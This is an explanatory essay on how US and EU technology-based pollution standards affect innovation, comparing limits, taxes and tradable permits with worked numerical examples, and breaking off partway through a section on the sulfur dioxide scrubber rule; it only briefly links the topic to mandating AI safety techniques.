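# How technology-based environmental standards affect innovation, and what this implies for mandating AI safety techniques

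## How a technology-based standard is set

A technology-based standard is a pollution limit that a regulator sets at the level a chosen control technology can achieve. The regulator finds a method that already works at some plants, measures how much pollution those plants still release, and makes that level the legal limit for the industry. The United States has relied on such limits since the Clean Air Act of 1970 and the Clean Water Act of 1972. The European Union regulates large industrial plants in a similar way.

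Critics, especially economists, argue that these standards discourage innovation because firms gain little from inventing better technology when the law only requires the best device available today. The economist David Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, noted that theoretical models all predict more innovation from market-based policies than from what economists call command and control. The law professor David Driesen (2003), in *Does Emissions Trading Encourage Innovation?*, found writers who claim that ordinary regulation prohibits innovation outright. Anyone can check that claim by reading the statutes, but the claim about incentives is harder to check because it requires evidence of what firms invented and installed. Lawmakers who wanted to require particular AI safety techniques would face the same objection.

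### Four ways to regulate one factory

A regulator could reduce the nickel that an electroplating shop rinses into a river in several ways. A design standard would require the shop to install a specific type of settling tank. A technology-based standard would set a discharge limit based on what such a tank can achieve. If shops with good settling tanks keep their discharge below 1.5 milligrams of nickel per liter, the regulator could forbid every shop to exceed that figure. The settling tank would be the reference technology, but a shop could meet the limit some other way. This is a performance standard, which requires a result and leaves the method to the firm. A limit based on what fish downstream can survive would also be a performance standard, but it would have no reference technology. Under emissions pricing, the shop would have no fixed limit and would either pay a tax on each kilogram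 of nickel or hold tradable permits from a capped supply.

Most technology-based standards are therefore performance standards too, though the name obscures this. The terms used in the literature obscure it further. The IPCC, the UN climate panel, used "technology standards" in its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) to mean rules that specify the polluter's equipment, which are design standards. The panel thought such rules worked best where polluters have few options, and warned that a regulator needs good information about each firm's costs to write them well. "Command and control" covers both design and performance standards, and Driesen blames that label for much of the confusion about what technology-based standards forbid.

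### Limits for air pollution

The basic US standards for new and substantially modified plants are the new source performance standards (NSPS). Under the U.S. Code's *Standards of performance for new stationary sources*, they must reflect the emission cuts achievable with the best system that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finds "adequately demonstrated" after considering cost, energy use and other environmental effects. According to the Congressional Research Service (2017), courts have let EPA treat technology as "demonstrated" if the agency can fairly project it for the future, as long as the projection is not speculative.

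An NSPS has to suit every new plant in an industry, though, which limits how strict it can be. In an old guideline for permit writers that it has posted online, EPA (2015) acknowledged that some plants can do better than the standard, and that revisions lag behind new technology because the agency is short of resources. EPA must review each standard at least every eight years unless it finds a review unnecessary. When it revises one, it must consider any emission cuts beyond the standard that plants already achieve. A firm that beats its limit therefore gives EPA evidence for a stricter one, which discourages firms from doing so. Economists call this disincentive the ratchet effect.

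Permit writers close part of the gap plant by plant. A large new plant in an area whose air already meets national standards needs a permit that requires the "best available control technology" (BACT). Despite the name, the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for this permit program defines BACT as an emission limit, set at the maximum reduction the permitting authority judges achievable for that plant after weighing energy, environmental and economic effects. This limit cannot be weaker than the NSPS.

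*A Critical Review of the Environmental Protection Agency's Standards* (Wilson, Martin and Friedland, 1990) describes how EPA began to demand more of permit applicants in 1987. Under EPA's 1978 guidelines, an applicant chose a control system and then explained why stricter ones would do unreasonable harm. A state with high unemployment could give extra weight to jobs. The change came with a dispute over a waste-to-energy plant in Honolulu. The plant's permit relied on removing high-sulfur material from the waste before burning it, and did not require scrubbers, which remove sulfur dioxide from exhaust gas. EPA's Administrator sent the permit back because he found that most similar plants in the region would use scrubbers and that the applicant had not shown "substantial and unique local factors" that justified a less efficient control.

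On December 1, 1987, EPA's air chief, J. Craig Potter (1987), in *Improving New Source Review (NSR) Implementation*, took up the same approach in a memorandum to all the agency's regions. The procedure goes by the name "top-down." The Michigan DEQ's *A Summary of the EPA Instructions For Conducting a BACT Analysis*, a guide from the state's environment department, sets out five steps:

1. Identify all control technologies.
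2. Eliminate the technically infeasible ones.
3. Rank the rest by effectiveness.
4. Evaluate the most effective controls and document the results.
5. Select BACT.

Suppose the available devices remove 95, 90 and 70 percent of a pollutant. The applicant starts with the 95 percent device and may choose the 90 percent device only by showing a substantial technical, economic or environmental objection to the better one. The U.S. Department of Justice's brief in *Alaska v. EPA* describes this as the approach permitting authorities commonly follow.

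An NSPS stays the same until EPA rewrites it, but top-down BACT can tighten as soon as someone installs a better device on a similar plant, because the next applicant has to explain why it should not do the same. This helps companies that sell control equipment and can burden a utility that has several more plants to build.

New plants in areas where the air fails national standards must meet the "lowest achievable emission rate" (LAER). The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for these "nonattainment" areas make LAER the stricter of two limits. One is the strictest limit in any state's plan for that kind of plant, unless the owner shows that it is unachievable. The other is the strictest limit that such a plant has achieved in practice. Popp explained that cost matters only if it would stop the new plant from operating at all. Wilson and colleagues thought the top-down procedure often made BACT equivalent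 to LAER, and the paper and forest products industries sued EPA partly on that ground.

Existing plants in nonattainment areas face a milder test, "reasonably available control technology" (RACT). The Illinois Pollution Control Board's *Reasonably Available Control Technology (RACT)* (1993) defines it in typical terms as the lowest emission limit a unit can meet with control technology that is reasonably available, considering technological and economic feasibility.

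### Limits for water pollution

Congress adopted technology-based standards for water pollution because the earlier approach had failed. Before 1972, states were expected to set quality standards for their rivers, and regulators who wanted to act against a factory had to prove that its discharge was causing a violation. *The Risk in Technology-Based Standards* (McCubbin, 2006) recounts that they brought very few cases. With a limit derived from treatment technology, regulators only have to show that the discharge exceeds the limit.

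*Industry Effluent Limitations Program in Disarray as Congress Prepares for Debate* (Reed 1982) describes the two deadlines that the 1972 law set for existing factories. By 1977 they had to match the "best practicable control technology currently available" (BPT), and by 1983 the "best available technology economically achievable" (BAT). Amendments in 1977 postponed the second deadline and reserved BAT for toxic and "nonconventional" pollutants. Ordinary pollutants, such as suspended solids, got a separate standard with its own test of reasonable cost. EPA writes these limits industry by industry, in rules called effluent guidelines, and each factory's discharge permit makes them binding. The agency must review the guidelines every year and revise them where appropriate, but outdated guidelines remain in force.

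"Best" means something different at each level. According to EPA's *Learn about Effluent Guidelines*, BPT has traditionally reflected the average of the best performers in an industry, while BAT represents the best performance the industry can economically achieve. McCubbin examined more than 100 water and air regulations and concluded that EPA roughly weighs benefits against costs when it picks the "best" technology, even where courts have assumed the choice is purely technical. This matters for innovation because cleaner methods may already exist when a limit takes effect, which EPA considered but judged too expensive.

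### The European version

European law uses the term "best available *techniques*," which the EU's 2010 directive on industrial emissions defines as the most advanced and effective ways of carrying on an industrial activity. The definition includes "methods of operation," so it covers how a plant is run as well as its equipment. Morag-Levine, in *Uniform and Locally Tailored Emissions Standards*, traces the system to a compromise between two national traditions. German regulators wanted the same controls on all similar plants, whatever their surroundings. British inspectors had since the nineteenth century required the "best practicable means," which they adjusted to local conditions. The Germans mostly prevailed, and the baseline controls on a European plant generally do not depend on how dirty the local air is. American air law depends more on local conditions, applying different tests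 in clean and dirty areas.

### From a reference technology to a number

To write an effluent guideline, EPA gathers information on an industry's practices, discharges, treatment methods and finances. It then chooses a model technology and derives limits from that technology's measured performance. How EPA derives the limits matters for innovation because it determines how much freedom firms have to comply using a different method.

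The electroplating shops discussed earlier can illustrate the process, with invented figures. The regulator has chosen settling tanks followed by filters as the reference technology, and finds three shops that run them well. Each has a year of daily nickel measurements. Nickel levels vary from day to day even at a well-run shop, so it would often exceed a daily limit set at its average. The regulator decides to tolerate about one bad day in a hundred, and calculates how far above its average each shop's nickel level rises on its bad days.

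| Shop | Average (mg per liter) | Level the shop exceeds 1 day in 100 (mg per liter) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1.00 | 2.5 |
| B | 0.50 | 1.60 | 3.2 |
| C | 0.60 | 1.98 | 3.3 |
| Mean of the three | 0.50 | | 3.0 |

The mean ratio, 3.0, is the variability factor. The daily limit is the average performance multiplied by that factor:

0.50 × 3.0 = 1.5 milligrams per liter

Shop A can now meet the limit with room to spare, while shop C will have to run its equipment more carefully even though it owns the reference technology. The limit is also three times the technology's average daily concentration, so a method that is steadier but no cleaner could comply. For example, a new process might average 0.7 milligrams, worse than any of the three shops, but reach only twice that on its one-in-a-hundred day. At about 1.4 milligrams, it would meet the daily limit, though it might exceed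 a limit on the monthly average.

A shop could also comply by rinsing with less water and recovering the nickel, or by plating with another metal. A facility must meet the numeric limit, but EPA states that effluent guidelines do not require it to install the model technology. A plant can get an adjusted limit if it shows that its process, costs or available controls are "fundamentally different" from those EPA studied, but, as Reed explains, a firm cannot avoid BPT merely because compliance would ruin it.

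### What the law lets a plant install

The air statute is even more explicit. Congress barred EPA from requiring any particular control system under an NSPS, with one exception. Where EPA cannot feasibly set or enforce an emission limit, for instance because nobody can practicably measure the emissions, it may prescribe a design, a piece of equipment or a work practice. Even then EPA must accept an alternative that a firm proves at least equivalent, and must switch to a numerical limit once one becomes feasible. (BACT permits follow a similar rule.)

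This is the basis for Driesen's point that true design standards are rare. He argues that economists have mistaken the technology an agency used to justify a limit for one it requires. His main example is the 1979 rule for coal-fired power plants, which set emission rates and removal percentages of up to 90 percent. It named no device, though many describe it as an order to install scrubbers. He also lists cases where industries complied in ways the regulator had not expected. When the US workplace safety agency limited formaldehyde in metal foundries, it expected them to use ventilation and enclosure. A few did, but most developed low-formaldehyde resins instead. Textile makers met a limit on cotton dust largely by modernizing their machinery.

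These cases refute the claim that technology-based standards prohibit innovation. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that such standards give firms little incentive to innovate, as Driesen admits. He thinks most traditional regulation probably does little to stimulate innovation, since firms can usually meet it with fairly cheap existing technology.

A limit can also favor its reference technology without requiring it. The regulator based the limit on that technology's record, so a plant that buys it has good reason to expect to comply, even on bad days. A new method has no such record, and if it misses the limit, the owner has broken the law. The legal scholar Richard Stewart argued that firms have strong incentives to adopt the reference technology because its use "will readily persuade regulators of compliance." Driesen replies that a firm can simply measure its emissions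 to show compliance, and that nobody has produced evidence of firms giving up a cheap, compliant innovation for fear of permit trouble. The reply has some force, but evidence about methods that were never installed would be hard to find, and Driesen himself says that few studies examine what firms did after a rule took effect.

How a limit is written can matter more than the regulator's attitude. The coal-plant rule required plants to meet an emission rate and also to remove a percentage of the sulfur. Plants could legally wash the coal before burning it, but washing alone probably could not reach the 70 percent minimum. In Honolulu, the applicant proposed a different approach and faced a presumption in favor of what neighboring plants were installing.

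The U.S. Code lets EPA waive a New Source Performance Standard (NSPS) for a plant that wants to try an innovative system not yet adequately demonstrated, if the system is likely to cut emissions further than the standard requires or to meet the standard at lower cost. The waiver ends no later than seven years after EPA grants it or four years after the plant starts up, whichever comes first.

### How to tell whether technology improved

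"Innovation" covers several processes that a standard can affect in opposite directions. Invention is the creation of a new method, adoption is its first commercial use, and diffusion is its spread to other users. Driesen reserves the word "innovation" for a nonobvious departure from earlier practice, so a factory that copies a competitor's established filter contributes only to diffusion. Learning by doing is the improvement that comes from building and running a technology many times, which can lower its cost without any new invention. A rule that makes every plant catch up with the best ones should speed diffusion almost by definition, but it might not encourage invention and might even discourage it.

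Researchers most often measure invention by counting patents. The patent office classifies patents by technology, so Popp could identify those for sulfur dioxide control and follow them over decades. He could not have done this with spending data, because US figures on air pollution research began only in 1972 and do not list sulfur dioxide separately. He dated each patent by its application year because applications closely track research spending.

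Patent counts have well-known weaknesses. A few patents are extremely valuable and others are worth almost nothing, so results describe an average patent and can miss a single breakthrough. Inventors' willingness to patent also changes over time, so a falling count may mean that ideas are running out or only that companies have become less inclined to file. Popp partly corrected for this by using sulfur dioxide patents as a share of all successful applications. Such adjustments don't capture learning by doing, or techniques that plant operators work out and never patent. Patent counts also don't show whether anyone installed the invention.

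Cost data are a more direct measure of what happened at the plants. Operating cost is the cost of running a device, and marginal abatement cost is the cost of cutting one more unit of pollution. Either can fall because technology improves, but also because inputs get cheaper or operators gain experience. Some studies treat any steady change over time as technological progress. Popp objects that research effort varies from year to year, so a smooth trend can place improvements in the wrong years.

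Removal efficiency, the share of a pollutant that a device takes out of the waste stream, shows whether devices got cleaner, which neither cost measure does. Raising it from 90 to 95 percent halves the pollution that escapes. But operators may run equipment only as hard as the limit requires, so recorded efficiency can stay flat even when a device could remove more. Popp matched the patents with plant-level records of both operating cost and removal efficiency, which let him test separately whether new inventions made scrubbing cheaper and whether they made it more thorough.

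## What a firm gains from a better method under standards, taxes and permits

Long before anyone had matched patents with plant records, economists predicted from theory that standards would discourage innovation. The theory concerns a firm that already controls its pollution and could switch to a better method. Requate (2005), in *Dynamic incentives by environmental policy instruments*, surveyed this work and set out the condition for switching. The firm compares its total cost under each method, counting both what it spends on cutting pollution and what it pays for the pollution that remains. It adopts the new method if

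(old abatement cost + old emission payments) − (new abatement cost + new emission payments) > F

where F is the fixed cost of buying and installing the method. Under a standard the emission payments are zero, because a firm pays nothing for pollution within its limit. Most of the case against standards rests on that missing payment.

Suppose a factory would emit 100 units of pollution a year without regulation. Cutting emissions to e units costs (100 − e)²/2 a year with its old method and half as much, (100 − e)²/4, with a new one. The marginal abatement cost, which is the cost of cutting one more unit, is 100 − e with the old method and half that with the new one. At 60 units, the old method costs 800 a year, and cutting one more unit would add about 40. All amounts below are annual, with F spread over the life of the equipment.

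### What each rule makes the method worth

If the law limits the factory's emissions to 60 units, the new method lowers its costs from 800 to 400. The factory will buy the method if F is below 400, and will keep emitting 60 units because it gains nothing by emitting less. If a design standard requires the old equipment, the new method is worth nothing to the factory, however cheap or clean it is.

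Under a tax of 40 per unit, a factory using the old method also emits 60 units, because it cuts pollution until cutting another unit would cost more than the tax. It spends 800 on abatement and 2,400 on tax. With the new method, it cuts emissions to 20 units and spends 1,600 on abatement and 800 on tax. Its total cost falls from 3,200 to 2,400, so the method is worth 800. Half of that comes from making the original cut more cheaply. The other half comes from cutting 40 more units, which costs 1,200 and saves 1,600 in tax.

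Suppose the government gives each of many identical factories 60 tradable permits, which trade at 40 before anyone has the new method. The first factory to adopt it cuts its emissions to 20 and sells 40 permits for 1,600. That covers its entire abatement cost, so it saves the 800 it would have spent with the old method. But each adopter needs fewer permits and the total supply is fixed, so the price falls as the method spreads. By the time the last factory decides, the price is close to 20. With the old method, that factory would emit 80 units, spending 200 on abatement and 400 on extra permits. With the new one, it would spend 400 on abatement and buy no extra permits, so it would gain only 200.

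| Rule | Cost with old method | Cost with new method | Value of new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design standard that excludes it | 800 | not allowed | 0 |
| Limit of 60 | 800 | 400 | 400 |
| Tax of 40 per unit | 3,200 | 2,400 | 800 |
| 60 free permits, first adopter | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| 60 free permits, last adopter | 600 | 400 | 200 |
| Limit that will tighten to 20 | 3,200 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

Calel (2011) points out in *Market-based instruments and technology choices* that the gap between early and late adopters depends on foresight. A firm that considers only today's permit price expects a gain of 800. A firm that expects its competitors to adopt the method will value it at the later, lower permit price from the start.

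The last row of the table shows the strongest theoretical argument for standards. A factory that expects its limit to drop to 20 would spend 3,200 a year with the old method and 1,600 with the new one. Vollebergh (2007), in *Differential Impact of Environmental Policy Instruments on Technological Change*, accepts the usual view that a fixed limit gives no reward for doing better than it requires, but notes that an expected stricter limit can reward an innovator more than a tax does. Firms have to believe the limit will tighten, though, and even then they may not buy early. Requate describes models in which a firm delays buying a method that would already pay for itself, because a better one may soon appear.

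A fixed limit rewards inventors for making the required cut cheaper but not for making a deeper cut possible, while a tax rewards both. For example, an add-on filter might work only on exhaust already cleaned to 60 units, and remove up to 40 more units for 20 each. Nobody would buy it under the limit of 60. Under the tax, each unit it removed would cost 20 and save 40, so the filter would be worth 800.

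These comparisons also assume that the tax and the limit are equally strict to begin with. A strict standard can easily provide more incentive than a weak tax. A tax of 20, for example, would make the new method worth only 200, half its value under the limit of 60. Regulators rarely know enough to match the two. Marin (1991), in *Firm incentives to promote technological change in pollution control*, observed that they typically choose emission targets fairly arbitrarily because they don't know what abatement costs.

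### Why economists ranked the instruments differently

The best-known ranking of these policies comes from a 1989 paper by Milliman and Prince. According to Requate's summary, they found that auctioned permits give firms the strongest incentive to adopt a new method, followed by taxes and by subsidies for cutting pollution, with free permits and standards tied for last. *Incentives for Advanced Pollution Abatement Technology at the Industry Level* (Jung, Krutilla and Boyd, 1996) gives nearly the same order for an industry whose firms differ, but ranks free permits above standards.

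The example reproduces Milliman and Prince's ranking if the gain is measured by how much each firm's costs fall once the whole industry has switched. With auctioned permits, each firm at first spends 800 on abatement and 2,400 on 60 permits. After the switch, the permit price halves, so the firm spends 400 on abatement and 1,200 on permits, saving 1,600. The same calculation gives a saving of 800 under the tax and 400 under either free permits or the limit.

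Requate objects that a firm deciding whether to switch doesn't weigh that saving. A firm that kept the old method while everyone else switched would also benefit from the cheaper permits. It would emit 80 units and spend 1,800, so it would get 1,400 of the 1,600 without switching, and switching would add only 200. The gain from switching is the same whether the government sells the permits or gives them away, since a free permit is worth its market price whichever method the firm uses. So the supposed advantage of auctions disappears, at least when no firm is large enough to move the permit price.

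The ranking changes again when we consider how many firms would adopt. Under permits, firms adopt until the falling permit price has reduced the gain from adopting to F, whereas under a limit, identical firms either all adopt or none do.

| Fixed cost F | Limit of 60 | Tax of 40 | 60 permits per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | all adopt | all adopt | all adopt |
| 300 | all adopt | all adopt | about 63 percent adopt |
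| 450 | none adopt | all adopt | one third adopt |
| 900 | none adopt | none adopt | none adopt |

At a fixed cost of 300, the standard produces more adoption than permits do. Requate concluded more generally that a uniform standard does not necessarily give the weakest incentive, contrary to the claims in the earlier papers.

More adoption is not always better. When F is 300, the limit costs each firm 700 a year, with 400 going to abatement and 300 to the new equipment. Permits hold average emissions to the same 60 units for about 680 per firm, because some firms find it cheaper to keep their old equipment and buy permits. The tax produces the most adoption partly because it has become a stricter policy, with emissions falling to 20 units per firm. If the government responded to the new method by cutting the permit supply to 20 per firm, the permit price would stay at 40 and the method would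 be worth 800 under both the tax and permits. Requate found that taxes and permits perform almost equally well when the regulator anticipates new technology or adjusts to it well. He still judged that pricing generally performs better than standards, but he was weighing the cost to society as well as the number of adopters.

The differences also shrink as the improvement gets smaller. If a new method made abatement 1 percent cheaper instead of 50 percent, it would be worth 8.00 under the limit, 8.08 under the tax and 7.92 to the last adopter under permits. These values are close because firms would hardly change their emissions and the permit price would hardly move. The textbook advantage of emissions pricing therefore applies mainly to large improvements.

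Many inventors of pollution controls don't pollute much themselves. Requate cites a finding by Lanjouw and Mody that the machinery industry developed 81 percent of innovations for cleaning up air emissions but used only 5 percent. An equipment maker earns what polluters will pay. In the example, it could charge each factory up to 400 under the limit and 800 under the tax, but only 200 under permits if it wanted every factory as a customer. Its earnings also grow with the number of factories that need the equipment, as Calel shows for patented methods. A nationwide limit can therefore create a large market, even though each sale is worth less than it would be under a tax.

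### When firms are large enough to affect prices

So far we have assumed that each firm is too small to influence the price of permits or of its own product. *Permits, Standards, and Technology Innovation* (Montero 2002) models two large competitors that choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. Under a fixed emission limit, a firm that finds a cheaper control method can expand production, and its rival cuts back in response, so the firm gains extra sales as a second reward for its research. Under tradable permits, the same research also lowers the price of permits, which reduces the rival's costs. The rival then expands production, which reduces the innovator's profit.

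In one of Montero's numerical cases, the incentive to begin research is 0.44 under an emission limit, 0.40 under auctioned permits and 0.10 under free permits. The units have no meaning outside the model. The incentive is stronger with auctions than with free permits because every firm has to buy permits, so each benefits when its research makes them cheaper. When customers are much more sensitive to price, firms have less market power and the three incentives are nearly equal, at 16.8, 17.3 and 16.2. Montero's rankings depend on how competitive the industry is, which a regulator might find hard to judge.

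Montero also distinguished limits on total emissions from limits on emissions per unit of output. Technology-based standards are often closer to the second kind, such as a limit on pounds of sulfur dioxide per unit of heat. He found that in competitive markets, limits per unit of output give firms less reason to do research than either permits or limits on total emissions. When a firm with a cheaper method expands, a limit on its total emissions forces it to clean up more, which makes the method more valuable. A limit per unit of output instead lets its emissions grow with production. Another economist, Bruneau, has disputed Montero's result. According to Requate, economists have seldom studied limits per unit of output, even though regulators use them most.

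### When a better method brings a stricter limit

A factory would gain 1,600 from the new method if it expects a limit of 20 regardless of what it does. The result is very different if the regulator tightens the limit only because the factory has revealed the method, which is known as the ratchet effect.

Suppose the regulator set the original limit of 60 because it considered it reasonable to spend 40 on cutting the last unit of pollution. With the new method, the marginal cost reaches 40 only when pollution falls to 20 units, so a regulator applying the same test would lower the limit to 20. The factory would then spend 1,600 a year. If it had kept the method secret and continued using the old one, it would have spent 800. Any new limit below about 43 units would leave the factory worse off than if it had never innovated, even if the equipment were free.

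A slow regulator softens the effect, because the innovator saves 400 a year until the limit changes. Heyes (1995), in *Lagged Regulation of Energy Industries*, modeled an agency that must update its standards as techniques improve but can choose when. Heyes showed that the agency can use the delay to influence the supply of clean technology. EPA's slow revisions may therefore partly protect innovators, although they also weaken the expectation of stricter limits that makes a new method valuable to everyone else.

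The ratchet mainly deters polluters. An independent equipment maker doesn't have to meet the stricter limit and would welcome it, because the most a factory would pay for its product would rise from 400 to 1,600. A polluter also gains little from hiding a method if a competitor or supplier is likely to reveal a similar one.

*The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) showed that even a polluter may want a tighter limit. When the limit drops to 20, the innovator's costs rise from 400 to 1,600, but those of a competitor that has only the old method rise from 800 to 3,200. If the two sell the same product, the innovator may gain more from its competitor's higher costs than it loses from its own.

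In Puller's model, the regulator announces a standard, firms do research, the regulator revises the standard in light of the results, and the firms then compete. Puller compared this with a regulator who can commit to the original standard. A monopolist faces only the ratchet effect, in which innovating leads to a stricter standard, so it has a reason to hold back. With commitment, the monopolist does some research and the regulator requires a 90 percent cut in pollution per unit of output. Without commitment, the monopolist does no research and the regulator requires only a 77 percent cut. The policy then achieves 83 percent of the possible gain to society, compared with 98 percent under commitment. With two equal competitors, the lack of commitment reduces research only slightly, and the required cut is 97 percent instead of 98 percent, because a firm that holds back risks letting its competitor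 innovate and bring on a standard that hurts the firm that held back.

This protection depends on the innovator keeping its advantage. When 80 percent or more of each firm's new technology leaked to the other, the two competing firms in Puller's model stopped doing research. But when one firm had moderately higher compliance costs than its competitor, the low-cost firm did more research under a regulator who could not commit. Puller warned that these results are sensitive to the equations and numbers he chose. They show that the ratchet need not dominate, but we can't tell from them how often it does.

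His examples suggest that some firms do want to burden their competitors. Whirlpool invested in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter efficiency rules. In 1991 the oil company Unocal gave California's air regulator research showing that certain changes to gasoline could cut emissions fairly cheaply. The regulator adopted standards that overlapped with Unocal's pending patents, which the company had not disclosed. Courts later allowed Unocal to collect 5.75 cents per gallon from refiners who infringed its patent. Shaping a standard can therefore reward research, though in Unocal's case at considerable cost to other refiners.

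A firm's strategic incentive to innovate also depends on the policy instrument. *The Strategic Use of Innovation to Influence Environmental Policy* models a monopolist whose regulator cannot commit to a policy in advance. The monopolist innovates more than it would under commitment if the regulator uses a tax, and less if the regulator uses an emission standard. Requate describes a related model in which a monopolist invests more because investing lowers its tax rate. Under a standard, innovation gives the regulator reason to tighten the rule. A regulator could try to reverse this effect by promising leniency to innovators. Requate describes one such scheme, in which a stricter standard becomes less likely as firms reach a certain stage of technical development.

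### Do permit buyers lose the incentive that sellers gain?

Driesen also challenges the case for permits. He accepts that a plant that can sell permits has more reason to innovate than it would under an ordinary standard. But the buyer uses those permits to avoid cuts that the standard would have forced it to make. He argues that economists who count only the sellers' incentive overlook the buyers', and he credits the economist David Malueg with building a model that includes both.

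This point is clearer with pairs of plants that have different pollution-control costs, instead of identical factories. Cutting pollution to e units costs the high-cost plant (100 − e)² and the low-cost plant (100 − e)²/3. The regulator can limit each plant to 60 units or give each plant 60 tradable permits, which would trade at 40 each.

| | Limit of 60 each | Trading |
|---|---|---|
| High-cost plant: units cut | 40 | 20 |
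| High-cost plant: abatement cost | 1,600 | 400 |
| Low-cost plant: units cut | 40 | 60 |
| Low-cost plant: abatement cost | 533 | 1,200 |
| Total abatement cost | 2,133 | 1,600 |

Trading saves 533 by moving cuts to the plant that can make them more cheaply, which leaves less cost for an inventor to eliminate. A method that made abatement 1 percent cheaper at both plants would save about 21 under the limits and 16 under trading. For small improvements, then, Driesen is right that trading can weaken the overall incentive.

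Larger improvements can reverse the result, because plants that trade can use a better method to cut more pollution. If a method made abatement 40 percent cheaper, the two plants together would gain 853 under the limits, while the first pair to adopt it under trading would gain 1,067. But if every plant adopted it, the permit price would fall to 24, and the last pair would gain only 384. Montero likewise found that when limits differ between firms, total research under standards can be higher or lower than under permits.

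Driesen's division into buyers and sellers is slightly misleading. Montero showed that in a competitive permit market, a firm's incentive doesn't depend on how many permits it received. If the government gave the high-cost plant all 120 permits, the plant would become a seller, but a better method would be worth just as much to it. The method saves a buyer the price of a permit and earns a seller the same amount. The high-cost plant has less incentive under trading because it cuts less pollution there, whether it buys or sells permits.

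The objection is more persuasive for technologies that start out expensive. Under the limit, the high-cost plant pays 80 for its last unit of abatement, so it would buy a new method that cost 60 per unit. Under trading, no plant would buy it, because permits cost 40. Driesen notes that useful technologies are often expensive at first and become cheaper as producers gain experience. A standard strict enough to make some plants buy at the early price might give such a technology its first customers. This would be an expensive way to support it, and it would work only if costs later fell.

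Driesen also denies that trading gives firms a continuing incentive to improve, because nobody needs further cuts once firms have met the cap. He is right that total emissions stop falling unless the government lowers the cap, but a firm can still profit from innovation. In the original example, permits still sell for 20 after every factory has adopted the new method, so a factory that found a way to cut another unit for 10 could sell the permit to a factory whose last unit of cuts costs 20. Telling which of these effects prevails requires measurements from actual trading programs.

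### When a cleaner process makes further cuts harder

Almost everything above assumes that a better method makes every further cut in pollution cheaper. But Bauman, Lee and Seeley (2008), in *Does Technological Innovation Really Reduce Marginal Abatement Costs?*, found that changes in a production process can raise marginal abatement cost. Amir, Germain and Van Steenberghe likewise found that only improvements in end-of-pipe equipment, which cleans waste after production has created it, lower the marginal cost at every level of abatement.

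*A Note the Cost of Pollution Abatement* (Bréchet and Jouvet, 2007) shows why with a simple model, which fits the running example after a change of scale. Suppose the original factory has no control equipment. It makes 100 products a year, emits one unit of pollution for each, and can cut pollution only by producing less. Cutting emissions to e reduces its profit by (100 − e)²/2, the same as the old abatement cost. A new process then halves the pollution per product. The factory now emits only 50 units at full production, but to eliminate one more unit it has to give up two products instead of one.

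At a limit of 60, the factory can run the new process at full production, which saves it the full 800. At a limit of 20, the new process lowers its total cost from 3,200 to 1,800, but cutting the last unit of pollution costs 120 instead of 80. Similarly, under a high tax of 80 per unit of pollution, the factory would emit 20 units with the old process and 30 with the cleaner one, because the cleaner process makes it worthwhile to produce much more.

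Calel extended Bauman and colleagues' model and concluded that a higher price on pollution can reduce the incentive to adopt a cleaner process. The new process is worth 1,400 to the factory at a tax of 40 and about 1,667 at a tax of 67, but only 1,250 at a tax of 100. At very high taxes, the factory produces so little that it gains less from producing more cleanly.

A constant tax still rewards a new method at least as much as an equally strict fixed limit, whatever the method does to marginal costs. A factory that pays the tax can keep its emissions where they were and save at least what it would have saved under a limit at that level, and it will change its emissions only if that saves more. In the example, the new process is worth 1,400 under the tax of 40 and 800 under the limit of 60. But the finding undermines the claim that raising the price of pollution always encourages cleaner technology.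 It also matters more for some pollutants than others. Calel notes that economists first applied the standard argument to sulfur dioxide scrubbers, which are end-of-pipe equipment, while few comparable devices for carbon dioxide were close to market when he wrote.

The effect of a process change also depends on how the regulator words the limit. Bréchet and Jouvet point out that a cleaner process puts a factory at a disadvantage if the law requires every factory to cut emissions by the same amount from its own unregulated level. A required cut of 40 units would cost the old factory 800 and the cleaner one 3,200, because the cleaner one emits only 50 units to begin with. If the law instead required every factory to cut 40 percent from its unregulated level, both would have to reduce production from 100 to 60 and each would lose 800, so the cleaner process would halve the factory's pollution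 without lowering its compliance cost.

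## Scrubbers under the 90 percent rule: lower costs without better removal

American coal-fired power plants offer a test of whether a fixed limit encourages cheaper pollution control but not deeper cuts. From the late 1970s, a technology-based standard required most new plants to remove 90 percent of their sulfur dioxide, and in 1990 Congress moved the industry toward tradable permits. Popp compared scrubbers from the two periods and found that inventions made before 1990 lowered the cost of running scrubbers but barely improved how much sulfur dioxide they removed.

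### How a scrubber works

In a wet scrubber, the exhaust gas passes through a tower where nozzles spray it with a slurry of water and limestone or lime. The sulfur dioxide dissolves in the droplets and reacts to form a solid calcium salt, which falls to the bottom with the slurry. *Wet and Dry Scrubbers for Acid Gas Control* (Sorrels, Baynham and colleagues, 2021) explains that the amount of gas absorbed depends largely on the area of contact between the gas and the liquid and on how long they stay in contact. Dry scrubbers, which use a powder or a thick slurry that dries in the hot gas, are generally cheaper but usually remove less sulfur dioxide.

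A plant can remove more sulfur dioxide by spraying more slurry into the same amount of gas. According to EPA's 2020 fact sheet *Flue Gas Desulfurization*, this also raises operating costs, because it uses more limestone or lime. Switching from limestone to lime, or buying special additives, also increases both removal and operating costs. A plant's removal efficiency therefore depends on how much its operator is willing to pay as well as on the state of the technology.

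Each further improvement takes more effort. Lange and Bellas (2006), in *Policy Innovation Impacts on Scrubber Electricity Usage*, use a standard engineering formula for the amount of scrubbing needed to remove a share x of the pollutant:

units of scrubbing = ln(1 / (1 − x))

One unit of scrubbing removes about 63 percent of the sulfur dioxide, and each additional unit removes 63 percent of what is left. Removing 90 percent takes 2.3 units, removing 95 percent takes 3.0, and removing 99 percent takes 4.6. A plant that goes from 90 to 95 percent therefore needs 30 percent more scrubbing.

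### What the rule required

The first federal standard for new coal plants, set in 1971, limited them to 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat from their fuel. Plants could meet the limit however they liked, and Lange and Bellas report that most did so by burning low-sulfur coal. That threatened mining jobs in states with high-sulfur coal, and Congress amended the law in 1977 partly to protect those jobs.

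The new rule covered boilers whose construction began after September 18, 1978. As Popp describes it, a plant could comply in either of two ways:

- emit less than 1.2 pounds per million Btu and remove 90 percent of its sulfur dioxide, or
- emit less than 0.6 pounds per million Btu and remove 70 percent.

The minimum removal therefore depended on the coal. The table ignores the small difference between reaching an emission limit and staying just below it.

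| Emissions without a scrubber (pounds per million Btu) | Minimum removal | Emissions with a scrubber |
|---|---|---|
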